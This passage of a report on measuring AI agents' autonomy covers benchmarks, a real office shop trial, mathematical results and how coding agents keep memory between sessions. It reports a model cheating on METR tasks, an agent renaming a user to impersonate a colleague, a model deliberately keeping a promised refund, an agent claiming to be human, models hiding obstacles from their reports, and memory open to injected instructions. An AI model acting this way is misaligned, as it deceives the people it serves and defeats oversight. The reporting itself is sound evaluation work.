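| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

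(The January figures predate the March correction.)

The widest interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If METR counts a cheating run as a failure, it may underrate an agent that could have solved the task honestly, but counting the run as a success credits the agent with work it never did.

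METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI provided those scores and also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The lowest figure is the most relevant measure of autonomy, because someone who hands over a job wants the work done, not just a passing test. But that figure depends on both what the model can do and how it behaved under METR's particular instructions. METR notes that the wording of the prompt can affect how often a model cheats.

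### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's next major update, published on November 20, included new tasks, some with far longer estimated human times than the old ones. Its title describes "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities" as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is well beyond the range that the previous suite could measure. Human times for tasks that long are expensive to collect, so the result depends on the accuracy of the estimates used instead.

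The update also added tasks that call for judgment, and the results were much less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a story in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers can train a model on programming and mathematics by having a program check its answers and rewarding the correct ones. That is much harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

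These results make it hard to treat a horizon as a measure of general ability. A person who can work alone for a week on a difficult program can usually judge whether the program is worth writing. GPT-6 Astra's week-long horizon and the unusable test designs suggest that current models can have the first ability without the second.

### From time horizon to autonomy

METR's long tasks test more than endurance. A typical one resembles debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. An agent that finishes a task like the debugging one must recover from its own mistakes without help, which supports the strong reading of autonomy, at least for work of that kind.

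The agent, however, starts with an unusually good description of the job. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success. Users of Claude Code make most of the decisions about what to do and what counts as done. In a METR task, no human helps during the run, but the person who wrote the instructions has already made many of those decisions.

METR accepts this point and describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. It also says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

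METR's human times also come from contractors who, like a new hire or a freelancer, have less background for each task than an experienced employee would. Suppose a newcomer needs eight hours to fix a fault in an unfamiliar payment system, while the engineer who built it needs two (invented figures). An agent that fixes the fault is credited with an eight-hour task but saves the company only two hours of that engineer's time. METR therefore recommends reading its task lengths as a newcomer's time. It also expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so an agent's horizon on software work is weak evidence of its horizon on a task such as negotiating a contract.

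A program can also pass its automatic tests and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. The clearest evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in open-source software and the projects' tests decide whether each patch, or proposed change, works. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives code quality and violations of the projects' conventions as the reasons. If maintainers rejected the same share of passing work from an agent that passes half of its tasks, they would accept only about a quarter of its attempts without changes.

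That calculation probably makes the agent look too weak. Maintainers also reject patches from people, who can often fix the faults after a review, and an agent might do the same. But if a reviewer explains what is wrong, the finished patch is no longer the agent's unaided work. METR reports a similar result from its own follow-up research, in which agents performed substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of by algorithm.

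The most severe criticism is Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. Naam compares the forecasts with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. By extending METR's results, he calculates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 177 times Google's, or about nine minutes. When Naam matches each company's figure to the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

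Even a 33-fold gap is too large to be explained only by whose time is measured, unless an experienced employee does in 15 minutes what takes a skilled newcomer a day. But the 26.7 hours is Naam's estimate, not a METR measurement. It is derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and assumes that the index still relates to METR's horizons as it did in the past. If that assumption is wrong, the calculated gap is too wide or too narrow, whatever the difference between tests and real work. Some of the jobs that employees give an agent may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses, whereas METR checks its tasks before using them.

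## How unattended agents do in real work

A customer's order lacks the preparation that goes into METR's tasks. The customer may leave out something important or reject the result for a reason nobody wrote down. Several newer tests are therefore based on work that a client has paid for or a professional has already finished.

### Freelance commissions

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 freelance projects. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects total over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 each. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another wanted an animated advertisement of about a minute for a tree-care company and supplied only a voiceover recording.

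The agent gets the client's brief and files and attempts the whole project. Human evaluators then compare its work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the agent's version. The main measure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in late 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the grading, has since listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The top two are separated by one project out of 240.

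Better models explain only part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety also moved to stronger harnesses, which give the agent more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project, and add a second agent that reviews each deliverable and sends it back for revision. Fable 5 scored about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8 in the same round of testing, but its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because its tokens cost more.

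If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 budget on each of the 240 projects, its 38 successes would have cost about $950 each, more than the average professional's fee. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished under the cap. But a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 good deliverables.

Many of the failures look good at first sight. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety says that none of the three Fable 5 deliverables it shows would pass as finished work. It also found that agents' success rate did not fall on projects that take people longer, so a time horizon is a poor measure of agents' ability at this work.

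### Professional projects graded by a script

Human grading is slow and expensive, so in *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to do without it. More than 250 experts contributed projects they had already completed, in 55 fields from brain imaging to circuit-board layout. The projects had often taken them days or weeks. The agent works on a remote computer with the relevant software installed and can't see the expert's result. In most cases, a script compares the agent's result with the expert's.

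The most common grading scheme sets a requirement that an agent must meet to score any points. In a machining task, for example, the agent scores zero if the cutting tool collides with anything, however accurate the shape. This is harsh, but a real machine shop is similarly strict about collisions.

In the first results, from June 2026, the best agent was OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, which fully passed 24.0% of the tasks. It earned 64.7% of the available credit on the easiest group but fully passed only 38.1% of those tasks, and it passed none in the hardest group. The same agent had solved 82% of Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work, so that score was a poor guide to how it would do on the experts' projects.

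Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Code running Opus 4.7. In roughly three quarters of them, the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach, which the researchers attributed mainly to a lack of professional knowledge. The agents tended to write an improvised script where an expert would have used the field's standard program.

Scores have since risen a lot. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the test, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 45.9% on its *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* leaderboard. A later list on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Fable 5.2 at 46.9%. Some of the rise from 24% may come from a change in the tasks, since the new version has 122 public tasks instead of 152. But on the new set, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the tasks and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, passed 42.6%, both in Codex, which points to a real improvement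 within a few months.

### Vague assignments

Automatic grading works only if someone has already decided what a good result is. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of a task they would reject, because it has no checkable target. They would accept a request to reproduce an existing game, because a script can compare the map and characters with the original. Many real assignments, like the rejected task, have no checkable target.

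The Remote Labor Index can include more open-ended work because people grade the results, but its briefs still have to contain everything the agent needs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed it and two similar tests. They expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on such tests rise, but argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could take over a profession.

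When instructions are unclear, models have often guessed instead of asking. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, cites an experiment in which models that lacked a necessary detail tended to make up a plausible value and carry on. The experiment dates from 2024, and current agents such as Claude Code do stop to ask, but this doesn't help if nobody is there to answer.

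An older test, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), did give agents colleagues to consult, played by language models. It simulated a small software firm with internal websites and 175 tasks. The best of the agents first tested completed 24% of them. In one run, the agent could not find the right person on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's. Newer tests use real assignments and professional software instead of invented assignments and simple office tools, and the models are far better. But the Remote Labor Index and Agents' Last Exam give the agent no one to consult, so they don't measure whether it asks for help when it should.

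In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave agents tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the same standards as human work. The agents had to gather the necessary context themselves. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller test, in which a researcher tried to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

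The 65% is a share of the points on a grading rubric, which is much easier to score well on than the share of jobs finished. On Agents' Last Exam, Gemini 4 Carbon earns 77.4% of the credit but completes only 45.9% of the tasks. A report that meets two thirds of the requirements may save its author a day's work, but someone still has to find the requirements it misses.

### A shop with real customers

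All of these assignments end when the agent hands something in, whereas running a business is ongoing and customers react to what the agent does. For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices, looked for suppliers and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

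The shop lost money. In Anthropic's account of the trial, *Project Vend* (2025), a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and gave discounts to people who argued for them. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Around April 1 it also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

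None of these mistakes happened on long or technically hard tasks. A customer who wants a discount will try a second argument when the first one fails, whereas a software bug doesn't change in response to an engineer's failed attempt to fix it.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had better records of customers, stock and costs, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks became rare. But employees could still talk the agent into bad deals, and it relied on them to catch legal problems. It was willing to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance until an employee pointed out that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. It also offered someone a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

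Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the rules at about the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. A simulation is better for comparing models. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in early 2026. The bank balance doesn't measure everything an owner would care about. In one case, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then deliberately kept the money.

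### What happens to code that an agent keeps extending

Software is also rarely finished. A customer who likes a program asks for another feature, and whoever wrote the first version has to live with its design. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested how agents cope when the earlier code is their own. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality AI output.)

The test has 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. The second checkpoint adds two more programming languages, the third adds searching by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds another three languages. An agent that built its first version around Python has a lot to rewrite by the end. At each checkpoint the agent starts a new session with the new specification and the existing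 code, but without the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests that decide whether it has passed.

No agent completed any problem from start to finish. The best one in the study, GPT-5.5, passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. This strict count includes all the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early bug can make an agent fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% when only the new checkpoint's tests counted, and 66.8% when only the tests of the main functions counted. A real customer would have complained about the early bug, and the agent could then have fixed it, so the strict figure shows how agents do without that feedback.

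Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity piles up in a few overgrown functions. The calculation starts with a function's cyclomatic complexity, $CC$, which is the number of independent paths through it and grows with every "if". With $L$ lines of code, the function's mass is

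$$\text{mass} = CC \times \sqrt{L}.$$

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a program might have one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and each small one has a mass of 20, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

The agents' code averaged 68% on erosion, against 34% for 473 human-run Python projects. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs. In one problem, Opus 4.7 kept adding cases to the program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The agents' code averaged 44% on verbosity, against 19% for the human-run projects.

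Erosion also rose over time in 53% of the human projects, but more slowly. The agents' erosion grew about five times as much per checkpoint as the typical human project's did per sampled commit (a saved change to the code). That ratio is weak evidence, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a commit may change only one line. The difference in the level of erosion is stronger evidence, but the human projects include large, established ones with several maintainers, while the agents were writing small programs from scratch.

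It is less clear whether the erosion did any harm within the test. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. It cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, the code started out cleaner but kept deteriorating. If messy code were the main cause of failure, the cleaner programs should have passed more tests. Problems with three to eight checkpoints may be too short for messy code to cause many failures, and the harm may instead fall on people who have to read the code later.

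Newer models have made much less progress here than on the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra has the best strict score on Snorkel AI's list, at 16.3%, but it passed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Its verbosity is down to 16%, below the average for the human projects, but its erosion is 56%, higher than GPT-5.5's.

### Who did what in two mathematical results

Mathematical research looks like the opposite case, because in two results from November 2026, AI did work that people had failed to do for decades. Both results also come with unusually direct statements about who contributed what.

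Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points of a network with the lowest total weight. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. In a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. They describe their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

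The other result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

| Part of the work | Minimum spanning trees | Riemann hypothesis |
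|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | A known open problem, presumably picked by the authors | A famous open problem, presumably picked by Alpöge |
| Steering | Very little human input, by the authors' account | Alpöge, until the late stages |
| Finding the proof | GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude doing most of the late work |
| Checking | The three authors | The proof-checking program Lean, its community and an outside mathematician |
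| Writing up | The authors simplified and clarified the argument | Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines in Lean's language |

The spanning-tree result is the stronger evidence of autonomy in the central intellectual work, although the Riemann hypothesis is a far more famous problem. Mathematicians had long considered both problems worth solving, so neither model had to find a question worth answering. People can also check an answer to either problem without trusting whoever produced it, which is rarely true of a floor plan or a pricing decision.

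The accounts of who contributed what come from the people involved, and nobody has rerun either project without those people. Alpöge's early guidance may have been essential, or Claude might have found the route alone. Two successes also don't show how often the same models fail on problems of this kind, which someone would need to know before leaving one to work unattended for a month.

### Whether to believe the agent's own report

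Lean, a program that checks proofs, will reject a false proof however confident the agent is. Most users have no such program to check an agent's work, so they rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Suppose an agent has to add up a year's invoices, and the file for March is missing. The user can find the file if the agent reports the problem, but if it adds up the other 11 months without saying so, the user gets a wrong total that looks right.

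In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports more omissions of this kind in its latest models. In two tests, these models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI also reports that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. It says that instructions it has added to Codex substantially reduce the omissions. Those instructions are part of the harness, so a company that runs the same models in its own software would have to write similar ones and test whether they work.

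A report can mislead by overrating the work as well as by leaving out an obstacle. The Center for AI Safety found that the agents on its freelance projects were usually too optimistic about their own output, so it added the second agent to criticize the work, which improved the results.

A reviewing agent is still a poor substitute for a person when the question is whether the work is good enough. The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which opened both the agent's and the professional's files and decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center tuned the judge so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched that of the human evaluators, about 3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

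| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still put the models in nearly the right order, so a developer can use it to help decide which of two agents is better, but a client can't rely on it to decide whether to pay. One of GPT-5.5's projects was a bathroom redesign that called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of the new room. The agent delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude, misshapen 3D model that looked nothing like it. Anyone who opened the 3D model in the right program would have seen the problem at once, but current agents, including the judge, are especially bad at operating such programs.

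## What an agent keeps between sessions

At each checkpoint of SlopCodeBench, the agent gets back only the code from its earlier work. Commercial coding agents keep much more, but most of it does not reach the next session automatically.

Suppose a programmer spends Monday afternoon with Claude Code, building a feature that exports invoices from a web application. The tests fail until the agent finds out they need Redis, a database program, running on the same machine. When the agent installs something with the tool npm, she tells it to use pnpm instead. She and the agent abandon the first design for the export file because one customer's accounting software rejects it. The agent also writes a short script that generates fake invoices for testing. The session runs long enough for one compaction. On Tuesday morning she opens a new session and asks for a second export format.

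The table shows what is left of Monday's work, going by Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026.

| What remains | Who writes it | When it comes back into use | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anthropic, in training | At every call, the same as on Monday | The user or Anthropic switches to another model |
| Conversation history | The harness, continuously | Only if the user resumes the session | Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default |
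| Compaction summary | The model, when the context window fills up or the user asks | Only if the user resumes the session | A later compaction replaces it |
| Instruction files | Mostly the user | At the start of every session | Someone deletes or overwrites them |
| Memory notes | The model, during the session | An index at the start, details when the model opens them | The user or the model deletes them, or the index outgrows its limit |
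| Skills | The user or the model | A one-line description at the start, the full text on use | Someone deletes them, or the model never loads them |
| Temporary scripts | The model | When a session still has their location | They go with the history, or earlier if the computer restarts |
| Changes to the project | The model and the user | When the model reads the changed files | Someone overwrites or reverts them |

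Tuesday's session starts with the instruction file, the memory index and the skill descriptions, but none of Monday's conversation. The agent can read the new code on disk, but it can't tell from the code why the first design failed, so it may well propose that design again.

Leth (2026), a developer, describes a loss of this kind in *Everything the model forgets between sessions*. He had banned a word from the interface of his food-journal app because it implied more certainty than the app could deliver. He replaced it everywhere but forgot to write the rule down. A few weeks later, a session with no record of the decision used the word again in new text. The text was reasonable, so nothing about it looked like an error. Leth adds that decisions to postpone work are lost in the same way. After a couple of weeks, a bug that someone chose to live with looks just like a bug that everyone forgot.

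The script for fake invoices is in the temporary folder for Monday's session, and Tuesday's session has a different one. The agent will probably have to write the script again unless it moved the file into the project or noted where it was.

### Resuming a session, and what compaction drops

The programmer could have resumed Monday's session instead. Claude Code would then have loaded the saved messages, tool calls and results, and continued with the same model. This keeps the most information, but the old conversation uses tokens on every message and takes up room that the new work may need. After a long break, Anthropic may show subscribers an estimate of how much of their usage limit the saved conversation alone would use. Keeping histories at all is also a security risk, because Claude Code stores them unencrypted. Anthropic warns that if a command prints a password, the password ends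 up in the file.

Even a resumed session does not restore everything. Claude Code compacted Monday's conversation, so the model gets the summary, any messages the compaction left unchanged, and everything that came after, but not the messages that were summarized.

Immediately after a compaction, Claude Code reloads the full main instruction file from disk, along with up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. If one of those files is longer than 5,000 tokens, Claude Code includes only its name. It reloads instructions that apply only to one folder when the agent next works on a file there. According to Anthropic, it does not reload the list of available skills, but it does reload skills that the agent has already used, shortening long ones.

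The instruction about pnpm therefore survives every compaction if it is in the main instruction file. If the programmer only typed it into the chat, it survives if the summary includes it. She can make that more likely by telling Claude Code what to focus on when it compacts.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a general framework for agent memory, points out that the choice of what to keep in a compaction is irreversible. The model has to make that choice before anyone knows what the next request will be. A summary that omits a rejected design will look complete until somebody suggests that design again.

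### What three products store by default

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two stores of text that carry over to new sessions. One is CLAUDE.md, a file the user writes containing instructions such as build commands and coding conventions. Claude Code loads the whole file at the start of every session, but Anthropic recommends keeping it under 200 lines because the model follows longer files less reliably.

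The other store is auto memory, which is on by default for sessions on the user's own computer. The model writes four kinds of notes: facts about the user, corrections and approved approaches, project details that aren't evident from the code (such as deadlines), and where to find outside information. It skips anything it could work out from the code, including bug fixes.

The programmer's correction about pnpm clearly belongs in auto memory. It is less clear whether the Redis requirement would be saved. Anthropic gives almost the same requirement as an example of something a user might ask Claude to remember. Without such a request, the model might treat it as another bug fix and save nothing.

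At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever limit it reaches first. The notes also belong to one code repository on one machine. In *Auto memory on 21 projects*, the user rulestack checked the memories of 21 projects and found that 17 were empty and that Claude Code had learned the same fix separately in three repositories. The sample is small, but the duplicated fix is expected, because a note from one repository does not load in another.

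Codex's memory feature is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Memories* documentation as of May 2026. When a user turns it on, Codex waits until a conversation has been idle for some time, then extracts notes from it in the background and merges them with earlier ones. The resulting files include a summary that goes into the prompt of each new session, a longer file that Codex can search, and recaps of individual conversations (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Memories*).

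A process that saves memories after the work is done can take into account how it turned out, which the model can't do when it writes a note halfway through. But those memories may not be available in the next session. OpenAI warns that they may not update right away, and Codex can skip the process altogether when a user is close to a usage limit.

Since August 2026, Codex users on a Mac have also been able to turn on Computer History, which records what they do in other programs and saves short text summaries of it in Codex's memory folder (Vaughan, 2026, *Computer History*). If the programmer edited the export code by hand on Monday evening, Tuesday's agent could find that out from the summaries. But text from a malicious website could also get into them, and Codex might treat it as an instruction in a later session.

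In March 2026, GitHub turned on memory by default for individual subscribers to its coding assistant, Copilot. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), each memory applies to a single repository, but Copilot's coding agent, code reviewer and command-line tool share it. Copilot checks a memory against the current code before using it, and memories expire after 28 days. GitHub concludes that stale or inaccurate context is "never used", which is too strong. The check should catch a note about a function that someone has since renamed, but it can't catch an outdated note about something the code doesn't show, such as a customer's preference. The 28-day limit will eventually remove that note, but it also removes correct ones.

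### Why only the state changes

In all three products the stored material is text, and the weights stay the same from one session to the next. In the update rule $U$ from *Continual Learning Exam*, the old weights, the old state and the latest experience together determine the new weights and the new state. Here the original weights $\theta_0$ never change, so only the part of the rule that produces the state, $U^s$, has any effect. Starting from a state $s_0$, the experiences $e_0$ and $e_1$ of the first two sessions give

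$$s_1 = U_0^s(\theta_0, s_0, e_0), \qquad s_2 = U_1^s(\theta_0, s_1, e_1),$$

and the pattern continues for as many sessions as there are. The weights still appear in every step, because the model writes the notes, and a better model may write better notes about the same afternoon.

How the state affects the agent's behavior is a separate matter, for which Luo and colleagues give a formula. Let $M$ be everything in the agent's memory and $m_t$ the part that the harness retrieves at step $t$. The model chooses its next action $a_t$ on the basis of its fixed instructions $I$, its latest observation $o_t$ and the retrieved memory:

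$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \text{Retrieve}(M, o_t).$$

The choice of action depends on $m_t$ but not directly on $M$. So with fixed weights, a note about Redis can change what the agent does only if the harness or the agent retrieves it. If the note stays in an unopened file, and the instructions and observations are the same as on Monday, the agent is just as likely as it was then to run the tests without Redis.

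### How the weights can change

An agent's work can also change the model's weights, most often through the developer's next training run. Developers can add records of users' sessions to the training data if the users' settings permit it, and commercial developers already train new models this way. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which documents the screen-reading feature that Computer History replaced, OpenAI could use the contents of memories to improve its models if the user's settings allowed it. Such training is no substitute for memory. Months after Monday's session, a new model might be slightly better at exporting invoices for everyone, but it would still lack the fact that this project's tests need Redis.

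A developer can also fine-tune a model, meaning train it further, on an agent's own records. The developer runs the agent on many tasks, keeps the successful attempts and trains the model to produce similar actions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards actions that lead to success, is a common alternative. Such training is an established part of how companies build agents, and it can continue after release. Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in September 2025 that it kept retraining its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the suggestions, and released new versions throughout the day. The learning took place in Cursor's training system, using combined data from many users, rather than separately in each user's editor.

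In SEAL, a 2025 research system from MIT, the model writes its own training data. It reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. The system fine-tunes the model on those statements, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning trains the model to write statements that lead to better answers. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues reported that the model answered 47.0% of questions correctly with this method, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. However, over successive updates, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages.

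Test-time training changes the model's weights, or a special memory layer, while the model is working on an input. The system trains on a task built from that input, such as predicting each next word of a long document. *Continual Learning Exam* counts this as continual learning only when the useful changes carry over to later work, rather than being discarded at the end of the document. SEAL and test-time training are still mainly research methods, and neither is among the memory features that Anthropic and OpenAI document for their coding agents.

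Storing lessons in the weights has advantages: the agent would not have to retrieve them, they would take up no room in the context window, and they might generalize beyond the case they came from. But *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists serious disadvantages. Once training has spread a lesson across the weights, it is hard to trace its source, limit its scope or delete it. Repeated updates can damage unrelated abilities. One bad session can also turn into a lasting habit, whereas the programmer can correct a wrong text note about Redis in a few seconds. Providers also serve the same weights to many customers, so a lesson that belongs to one company would require a separate copy or add-on.

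### Five meanings of memory and learning

Developers use "memory" and "learning" for at least five things: storing information, recalling it, adapting within a session, improving across tasks, and improving the learning process itself. An agent can do each of these without doing the next.

Claude Code stores each conversation in full, but a new session loads none of it. Corvoysier (2026), who introduces a tool for searching these records in *Give Your Coding Agents a Memory You Own*, calls them "only potential memory". For example, the records may include the reason a team stopped using a component, but an agent can't find it among ten thousand turns of conversation with an ordinary text search.

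Recall doesn't guarantee a change in behavior either. An agent can load the note about pnpm, answer correctly when someone asks which tool the project uses, and still run npm. Anthropic says Claude isn't guaranteed to follow an instruction file strictly, especially if the instructions are vague or conflict. Some memory benchmarks would miss this failure. LoCoMo, for example, tests whether a model can answer questions about a long history, but not whether it does later work any better.

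*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes checking four things in order: whether the information survived, whether the agent could access it, whether the agent used it, and whether the result improved. In the pnpm example, the agent passes the first two checks and fails the third.

An agent adapts within a session when it changes course in response to something that has just happened, such as a failed test. It needs no persistent state for this because the failure is still in its context window, but it may have to learn the same thing again in a later session. Dolezal (2026), in *Turning Coding Sessions Into Shared Agent Memory*, examined 107 sessions in which agents worked on an open-source project. In 59 of them, across 40 tickets, the agents learned the same build requirement. In one session, the tests failed because a package was present but nobody had compiled it.

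Dolezal's employer, Dosu, sells shared memory for agents, so it has an interest in finding this kind of waste. But Dolezal also reports that Dosu's own stored pages contained incorrect file paths and a claim that its cited source did not support. An agent that relied on those pages could do worse than one that investigated the problem from scratch.

An agent improves across tasks when earlier work makes a later task go better. If the Redis note saves Tuesday's agent from a failed test run, the agent has improved in this sense. But the way it learns has not changed, because Anthropic still decides which kinds of notes the model should write and how much of the index loads.

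*Continual Learning Exam* uses a five-tier scale for how much of the learning process an agent controls. At the lowest tier, predefined rules determine what the agent learns from, when it updates and how it reuses what it has learned. At the second, the agent makes these decisions itself for a familiar type of task. At the highest, it also picks its own research problems. The paper places Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork mostly at the lowest tier, with signs of the second because they have some choice about what to keep.

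To improve its learning process, an agent would have to change the update rule $U$ as well as the notes that the rule produces. For example, it might find that several old notes had misled it because the code had changed, and start testing any note more than a month old before relying on it. If it kept this rule and learned more reliably afterwards, the new state $s_{n+1}$ would have improved the next update, $U_{n+1}$. *Continual Learning Exam* calls a lasting improvement of this kind recursive self-improvement. To test for it, an experimenter would have to give the same agent the same experience under the old rule and the new one and compare how much later work improved, because a growing collection of useful notes is not evidence of it.

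### When a new model takes over

If the programmer switches to a newer model on Wednesday, the weights change, but the new model can still read the same instruction file, notes and skills. A resumed session normally stays on its old model.

Other kinds of memory are harder to transfer to a new model. Some research systems store activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads, which work only with the model that produced them. Lessons that a developer trained into the old model's weights don't carry over either unless the developer includes them in the new model's training.

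Text notes can become outdated when the model changes. Suppose an older model often made mistakes in large edits, so a note tells it to change no more than one function at a time. A newer model might handle large edits well but still follow the note and work more slowly. Claude Code has a command that audits instruction files for problems, including instructions written for older models.

The programmer can easily miss that the notes have become harmful, because the new model may do better overall. Suppose the old model scores 50% without its notes and 60% with them, while the new one scores 68% without them and 65% with them (invented figures). The gain from experience has fallen from 10 points to minus 3. The programmer, who always leaves the notes in place, sees only an improvement from 60% to 65% and has no reason to suspect them.

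## Turning past work into written lessons and skills

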